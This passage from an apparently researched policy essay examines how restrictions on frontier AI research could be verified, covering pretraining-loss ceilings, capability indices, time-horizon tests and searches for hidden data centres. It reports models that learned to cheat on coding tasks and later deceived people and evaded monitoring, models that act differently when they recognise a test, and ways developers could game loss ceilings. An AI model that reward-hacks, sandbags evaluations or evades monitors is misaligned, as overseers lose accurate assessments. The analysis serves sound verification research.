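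Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, although almost three years separated them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. The measure doesn't capture extra inference either. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

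Kaplan also expects that if a ceiling stops developers from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including ways of cheating the grader. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, connects this with Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks later deceived people and evaded monitoring in situations they had never been trained on. A ceiling meant to allow time to improve monitoring could therefore make models harder to monitor.

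Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. He would combine measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants to involve embedded evaluators and independent testers. Anthropic has offered to share data with OpenAI and others.

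His third measure is the closest to what a verifier of automated research needs, but it is also the least precise. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. A verifier could not use such an imprecise estimate to enforce a rule that allowed a 1.5-fold speedup.

### How to raise a loss on purpose

Under a loss ceiling, a developer may want a bad test score, which is much easier to produce than a good one because a good score requires a better model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity no matter how capable it is.

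A subtler version would be hard to notice. Suppose the ceiling is a loss of 0.76 and a developer's model has reached 0.70. If the developer made the model give every correct token 6% less probability, the loss would rise by −ln(0.94) ≈ 0.06 and the model would appear to comply with the ceiling. The developer could then undo the change in the next stage of training.

A developer could also get around the ceiling by stopping the official pretraining run early, having the model tested, and resuming training on ordinary text under a different name. Developers already mix and repeat the stages of training, so an inspector could not assume that the resumed training was meant to evade the ceiling.

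Testing at many points would help with both. If the verifier measured the loss of every registered checkpoint, it would notice a model that suddenly got worse at prediction and later recovered. Fingerprints could confirm that reinforcement learning began from the same weights the verifier had tested. Kaplan suggests that scrutiny by regulators might also deter developers from gaming the measure. That seems plausible for a domestic company whose employees could report the gaming, but it would not reassure a rival state.

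### Why the scales differ

OpenAI measures loss on OpenAI's code and Anthropic measures it on Anthropic's, so a loss of 0.76 at one company can't be compared with a loss of 0.76 at the other. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the two loss curves but not their levels. That would be enough for each company to limit itself relative to its own past, but not for a common limit, because a company with tidier, more repetitive code would reach it sooner.

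Differences in tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, add to the problem. Suppose one tokenizer turns a file into 3,000 tokens and another turns it into 2,500 longer ones. Two models that predict the whole file equally well, with a total loss of 2,400, would have average losses per token of 0.80 and 0.96. Critics have pointed out that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so even its own curve may need a correction. A simple solution is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

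A verifier could avoid using company code by writing a common test from text that is kept secret and is newer than any of the models' training data. Ivanov measured open models this way on nine collections of recent text, covering code, web pages and miscellaneous material. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, so the choice of text may matter less than critics of OpenAI's code test feared. However, the developers of those models had no reason to do badly on one kind of text. Scher mentions a possible rule that would limit code to 5% of a model's training data, and a model trained under it would probably predict code poorly whatever its other abilities.

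The common test would have to change regularly because text leaks. A new version might be easier or harder than the last, but the verifier could correct for that by running one old, published model on every version. The tests could be run in a sealed facility that releases one number per model. The developer would reveal very little, although Pachocki's hesitation over publishing OpenAI's curve shows that even one number has some value to a competitor.

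### How much a ceiling would leave free

Ivanov tried to measure how quickly models improve when their perplexity stays the same. He used 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging in size from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one he measured the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure, from that perplexity and the release date:

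score = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The improvement that perplexity does not explain, *c*, was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

If the same holds for the leading developers, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Advances that would have taken a year would take about 23 months, or from 16 to 34 months within Ivanov's interval. He considers that slowdown better than nothing and possibly the right amount.

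It is quite uncertain whether it does hold. Nineteen models over 18 months is a small sample, and Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too big for his machine. Restricting the sample further, for example to models from one developer, moved the estimate noticeably, though 52% stayed within the error bars. The developers in the sample also weren't working under a cap. Developers who couldn't improve pretraining would move people and chips to the later stages, and progress there would probably speed up. Kaplan worries about this same shift, and it makes half the old speed look optimistic.

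### Combining many tests into one score

Testing the finished model captures the gains that loss doesn't capture. But most individual tests quickly stop being informative, because two models that both score near 0% or near 100% look the same even if one is much better.

Ho and colleagues deal with this by joining about 40 tests together. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which determines how quickly scores rise. A curve of this kind has the form

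expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and one whose capability is 2 units higher scores 88%. Models 5 and 7 units above the test's difficulty score 99.3% and 99.9%, which are so close that telling the models apart requires a harder test. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

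In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, the method reliably detected the change within two to three months. By then, a developer would have made four to six months' worth of progress at the old rate, so the detection would be late but still useful to a verifier. The simulations had a single, abrupt change, and a gradual one would be harder to detect.

Real scores are also noisy. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so the interval spans five months of progress. An inspector needs a series of scores to detect an unexplained gain equal to a few weeks of progress.

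The date and size of an acceleration can also depend on the measure. The 2024 acceleration began in April and was 90% on Epoch AI's index, but began in October and was 40% on METR's measure of task length. The scale matters too, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a steepening curve on an ordinary one. The parties would have to agree in advance on the measure and scale that define normal progress, or each could choose whichever suited its case.

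They would also need to use the same index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use and added hundreds of tests, most of them private. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the two versions share too few tests for their scores to be comparable. For example, Anthropic's score of 149 for o3 can't be compared with Epoch AI's score of 154 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Finally, developers can train a model to do well on particular tests without making it better at anything else. That would raise a false alarm under a rule about unexplained gains, so developers would have a reason not to do it. But a developer that wanted to hide its progress could neglect the tested skills and concentrate on others.

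### Abilities that are harder to test

A general index may also give too little weight to AI research, the skill that matters most here. METR tests this skill more directly with a measure of task length called a time horizon. It has skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, to find out how long each one takes them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the people METR tested.

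These abilities "are getting harder to measure", as the second half of the paper's title puts it, partly because measuring them takes so much human work. If three people each attempted 100 tasks of 27 hours, they would work 8,100 hours, or about four person-years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, tasks would have to be ten times as long a year later, and the same exercise would take 40 person-years. The model would have improved again long before the three people finished.

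Another difficulty is that models' remaining weaknesses are in work that is hard to score. METR added tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing a research direction is similar work, and it may be the last part of AI research that needs people. An inspector would want to know when models became good at it, but would have to rely on experts' opinions instead of an automatic score.

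This complicates any agreement that limits research ability. Scher suggests that parties might require models to score below some threshold on tests of AI research. A model could score below the threshold because it is bad at research or because the tests don't cover what it is good at.

### Models that recognise a test

More capable models often notice when someone is testing them, and Scher lists the lack of tests robust to this among the main obstacles to the approach. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes how the findings have changed. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model behaved less deceptively when it reasoned that it was being evaluated. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised an artificial scenario, and that it behaved less ethically when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest.

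The direction of this bias depends on how the model interprets the test's purpose, so testers have no standard correction for it. It most affects Kaplan's second measure, the ability to evade monitoring, because a model that is good at evading monitors might not show that ability when tested.

Pretraining loss is among the hardest measures for a model to distort. The tester measures the probabilities a pretrained model gives to ordinary text, so the model has no task to fail and probably can't tell the test from its training text. But loss is also the easiest measure for a developer to distort, so a verifier has good reason to use it together with an index. A low loss with an unremarkable index score might mean that the model was underperforming, or only that the developer hadn't finished training it.

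### Following up a gain

When a score rises more than expected, several explanations are possible, and most of them are innocent under at least some agreements.

| Possible cause | Is it a breach? | What inspectors would check next |
|---|---|---|
| An undeclared training run | Yes, if the run needed declaring | Chip time at known sites, and signs of other sites |
| A better training method | Yes under a ban on such research, no under a compute cap | Training code and research records |
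| Better training data | Only if the rule covers data | The data, and the inference that produced it |
| More inference or better tools on each task | Usually not | The same test with a fixed allowance |
| Test questions in the training data | Usually not, but the score is worthless | New questions |
| Chance | No | The same test again |

The score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, and they can be hard to separate even with other evidence, as the dispute over what sped up Anthropic's research shows. Scher thinks measured performance can never prove a breach and can only show that inspectors should look further.

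A ceiling on the score itself is easier to enforce than a rule about unexplained gains, provided that the score still tracks something dangerous. If the parties agree that no model may go below a loss of 0.70 on a common test, and a registered model measures 0.68, the developer has broken the rule whatever caused the improvement. Inspectors would only have to show that they tested the right weights in the agreed way.

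A flat score is weak evidence in either case. Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a test result is only a lower bound. The score would also not reveal better methods that a developer had kept out of every model it submitted.

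## Searching for research that was never declared

Inspectors can test only the models they receive and read only the records of organisations they know about. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher concludes that the hardest problem in checking a research ban is the risk of secret data centres. Such a site could run both forbidden experiments and the AI systems that plan them and write their code.

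### What a hidden project needs

Until AI research is automated, a hidden project needs both chips and some of the few people who can advance frontier AI. Once it is automated, Scher writes, "only compute is needed". Strictly speaking, the project would also need the weights of a model that is good at research, and a few people to manage the work and maintain the chips.

An undeclared project might not need many chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. If the number were two million, a thousandth of those chips could run the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, which is probably comparable to the research staff of a frontier company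 today.

Those AI researchers would need more chips to run experiments, but small experiments need very few. MIRI's draft treaty would allow 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, those chips could provide enough compute each year for about 200 research projects of 10²¹ FLOP each.

A legal ban would discourage many people from doing the prohibited research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. But a state running a secret programme can exempt its own researchers from punishment, and AI systems could do the work of the people who stayed away.

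| Means of search | Trace it relies on | Does the trace survive automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | People who know about the project and are willing to report it | Weakly, because fewer people know |
| Interviews | Admissions, and contradictions between people's answers | Weakly, for the same reason |
| Financial intelligence | Payments for chips, rented computing and staff | Partly: salaries shrink, but somebody still has to pay for computing |
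| Signals intelligence | Messages and other electronic communications | Partly, because fewer people need to write to each other |
| Satellite and heat imaging | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Yes, at large sites |
| Electricity records | A high load that hardly varies between day and night | Yes, down to small sites if the records are reliable |
| Chip supply records | Production, sales and shipments | Yes |
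| Short-notice inspections | Chips, files and logs at a suspected site | Yes, if inspectors know where to go |

### Following the chips

Automating research makes chips the best thing to search for. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory, but they also have to find the ones that companies bought before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as forbidden sites get smaller, this search fails before any other part of verification.

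Sales records show who owns most chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. When Epoch AI catalogued the largest data centres, the sites it identified held only 15% of the chips.

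The AI Futures Project is more optimistic in Plan A, its proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide and chip companies keep customer records. If the total is 20.2 million, the missing 1.5% is still about 300,000 chips.

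Customs records could help narrow the search. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import many more chips than their declared data centres need. They also think infrared images are a promising way to find large sites, because chips give off so much heat.

Satellites are best at finding sites of at least 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100s. At that size, a data centre has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100s, the equipment resembles what hospitals and supermarkets use. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. They add that if a state actively hides its sites, inspectors can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

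### Searching the electricity grid

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. They draw it steadily day and night, whereas a typical business averages about half of its peak use. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a load nearly as steady as a data centre's. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States already record use at least hourly, which is frequent enough to spot this pattern.

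Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro searched for stolen electricity by comparing how much its power lines delivered with how much its customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimates that cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 H100s. BC Hydro eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%.

Inspectors would still have to visit sites that they couldn't rule out using records. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 places that might house 16 H100s without standing out, and calculates how many random visits a year inspectors would need to make for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. Two years is roughly the longest training run worth starting under a treaty, because a run started later with better methods would overtake a longer one. The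 last row of the table applies the same calculation to a single research site.

| Hidden activity | Sites of 16 H100s | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| Training run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| Research at one site | 1 | about 112,000 |

US workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. Searching for any of the three training runs looks feasible at that scale, but searching for one research site would take nearly four times as many visits. All these search estimates assume that inspectors recognise a hidden site whenever they visit one.

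The method also depends on unfalsified grid data. It therefore suits a government searching its own territory, but a rival state would have to trust records supplied by the government it suspected, or obtain the data through espionage. Checking customers' electricity use also raises privacy objections, although American law protects this information less strongly for businesses than for homes.

### What people can still reveal

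Scher suggests modelling whistleblower programmes on the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state that broke a treaty might never pay a fine, so the verifier would probably have to fund the rewards itself. It could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may matter more than money to someone reporting a secret state programme.

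The programmes are much less likely to expose a project that few people know about. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 300 people, about as many as OpenAI credited for GPT-4, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. With 10 people, it is about 10%.

A verifier can partly compensate by making the violation easier to recognise. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, and having inspectors regularly meet staff in person. A technician who repairs servers might not know what the AI systems on them are researching, but could notice that the building is missing from the list of declared sites. However, Parshall estimates that 16 H100s need only about one hands-on repair a year, so a small research site might have just one visiting technician.

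Baker and colleagues also mention the possibility of AI whistleblowers. An agreement could require developers to train AI systems used for engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could try to remove this behaviour, but the people who did so would know about the violation and might report it themselves.

Interviews rely on many of the same people and work only if investigators know whom to question. Scher suggests having the researcher's home country oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment. He also wants more research on lie detection, which might make a small number of interviews more informative. However, scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

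Financial intelligence depends less on staff. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs records. This could expose a purchase of thousands of chips, but eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, an ordinary equipment purchase for a business.

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications or recruit informants without the suspected state's permission. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood agencies with noise and disinformation, so human sources will become more important. But automated research leaves fewer people to recruit. The project's leaders would know the most but are probably the least likely to talk.

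Some rule-breakers may be easy to find because, as Scher points out, researchers who oppose the ban on principle might publish their results or organise events. Reading public papers could catch those who publish, but it would do little to detect a secret state programme.

### Inspecting a suspected site

A tip or a strange power reading is useful only if somebody can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a strong right of inspection. Any member can request a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well the right would work against a state determined to resist.

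Scher proposes something similar for AI, with warrants to search buildings, computers and files. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve each warrant. This would stop a government from going easy on its own researchers and give it some protection against foreign inspectors who wanted to search military or commercial sites for other reasons.

Inspectors who reached the right building would have a good chance of finding evidence, because even a secret project needs records of its experiments. Under an agreement that limits undeclared chips, inspectors might not need to read those records. Finding 100 H100s at an unlisted address would prove a breach of MIRI's draft treaty, whatever the chips were used for. If an agreement banned only research, inspectors would have to work out what the chips were used for.

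Even with the right to inspect, inspectors still need to know where to go. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on these agencies too.

### Whether hidden research needs large clusters

Scher argues that a new method is worth much less unless it is used on a large cluster, where a review of training code could catch it. This is the main reply to pessimism about finding undeclared research at small sites.

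This argument works well for the largest models. Completing a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s. Parshall calculates that these would draw 32 MW around the clock, as much as 26,000 homes. But a hidden project might not need to train a model that large. The table shows what smaller clusters could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | For comparison | Chance of finding the site |
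|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10²² | Half the draft treaty's limit on further training of an existing model | Reasonable only with reliable grid data |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | About the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run | Poor by satellite, better with other evidence |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Three times the EU threshold for systemic risk | Good, unless the state actively hides it |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Three times the revoked American reporting threshold | Very good, though not certain |

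A site with 1,000 H100s could therefore repeat a major 2024 training run in about three months, and the resulting model would be better if the site's research had found better methods. The site could also start from an existing model. Chan and colleagues suggest that repeatedly improving one model after pretraining might avoid the long training runs that would otherwise slow progress. A project that worked this way might both do its research and use the results at the hidden site.

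Barnett's results suggest that many good ideas can come from small experiments, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some of the best ideas need large ones. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, say that more data is needed to settle the question. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in huge training runs. But researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and AI systems that do research might learn to make better predictions.

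A small hidden site will fall behind if experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. If they don't, the site will be limited mainly by the quality of its AI researchers. A verifier can't safely assume that experiments have to grow, but it would be equally wrong to treat every hidden cluster of eight chips as a route to superintelligence. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed more than eight chips, and a cluster that size could run only a few AI researchers if it also had to run their experiments.

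### Keeping capable models out of reach

Inspectors can't find every small group of chips, so it would help to keep hidden projects from getting a model that is good at research. Without such a model, a project would need human experts again, or a cluster large enough to train its own model, both of which are easier for inspectors to find.

A model's weights are difficult to protect because they are just a file. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the file can take up terabytes, but anyone with unthrottled access could copy it easily. Limiting how fast data can leave the building gives the developer time to notice a theft. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. The article describes purpose-built, fortress-like data centres as the most straightforward protection.

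IFP expects the weights of companies' internal models to become more valuable to foreign spies as research is automated. It recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies agree on security guidelines for weights and test the guidelines in a government facility. Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

A verifier also can't check afterwards that nobody stole a model. Inspectors can count chips, but copying a model's file leaves the original unchanged, and the copy can be copied again. A developer may be able to show that its security is good, but it can't prove that nobody else has its model.

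A state may not need to steal a model's weights, either. The United States and China both have companies that train advanced models, and a government that wanted to cheat could ask one of its own companies for the weights. Other groups can download a published model. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a model eight months old can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can.

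Security would therefore work best alongside limits on training and publishing models that can do AI research. Developers could also try filtering the training data to make models worse at AI research, or training them to refuse it, but Scher warns that neither method is robust yet. The longer the parties wait, the more capable the models already in circulation will be.

### Why experts disagree about hidden research

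Some doubt that verification could be ready in time. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) calls arms control a poor model for AI. He quotes Anthropic's warnings that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that earlier verification systems took decades to build. He adds that any pause would require control of the chip supply chain and China's participation, which he thinks is unlikely. Even so, he prefers a collective effort to doing nothing.

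Whether an AI project is easier to hide than a missile silo depends on the project's size. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is hard to hide from satellites and from a grid operator. A research project on eight chips is much easier to hide than a silo.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but might be able to within a few years if they make a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions such as rapid progress in algorithms. However, most of their design is for checking known data centres. To limit undeclared ones, they rely on satellite images and intelligence operations, which they don't expect to reveal everything a rival computes. Their optimism about known sites is therefore compatible with Scher's worry about secret ones. Scher remains uncertain how easy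 a research ban would be to verify overall.

IFP expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the work of confirming the other side's compliance if governments wanted a deal before the new technology was ready. It wants American agencies to start finding out now where foreign competitors have large quantities of computing power and how they use it. Relying on intelligence agencies seems a sensible fallback for large sites, but they would have the same trouble with small ones as everyone else. They may also be unable to show their evidence to other countries without exposing their sources.

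The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of agreement in mind. In a summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Plan A allows open projects to continue under inspection, so a slow secret project would fall further behind. Under a complete halt, a secret project working at a tenth of the normal pace would be ahead by a year's worth of normal progress after ten years. An agreement that slows research can therefore tolerate more undetected chips than one that stops it.
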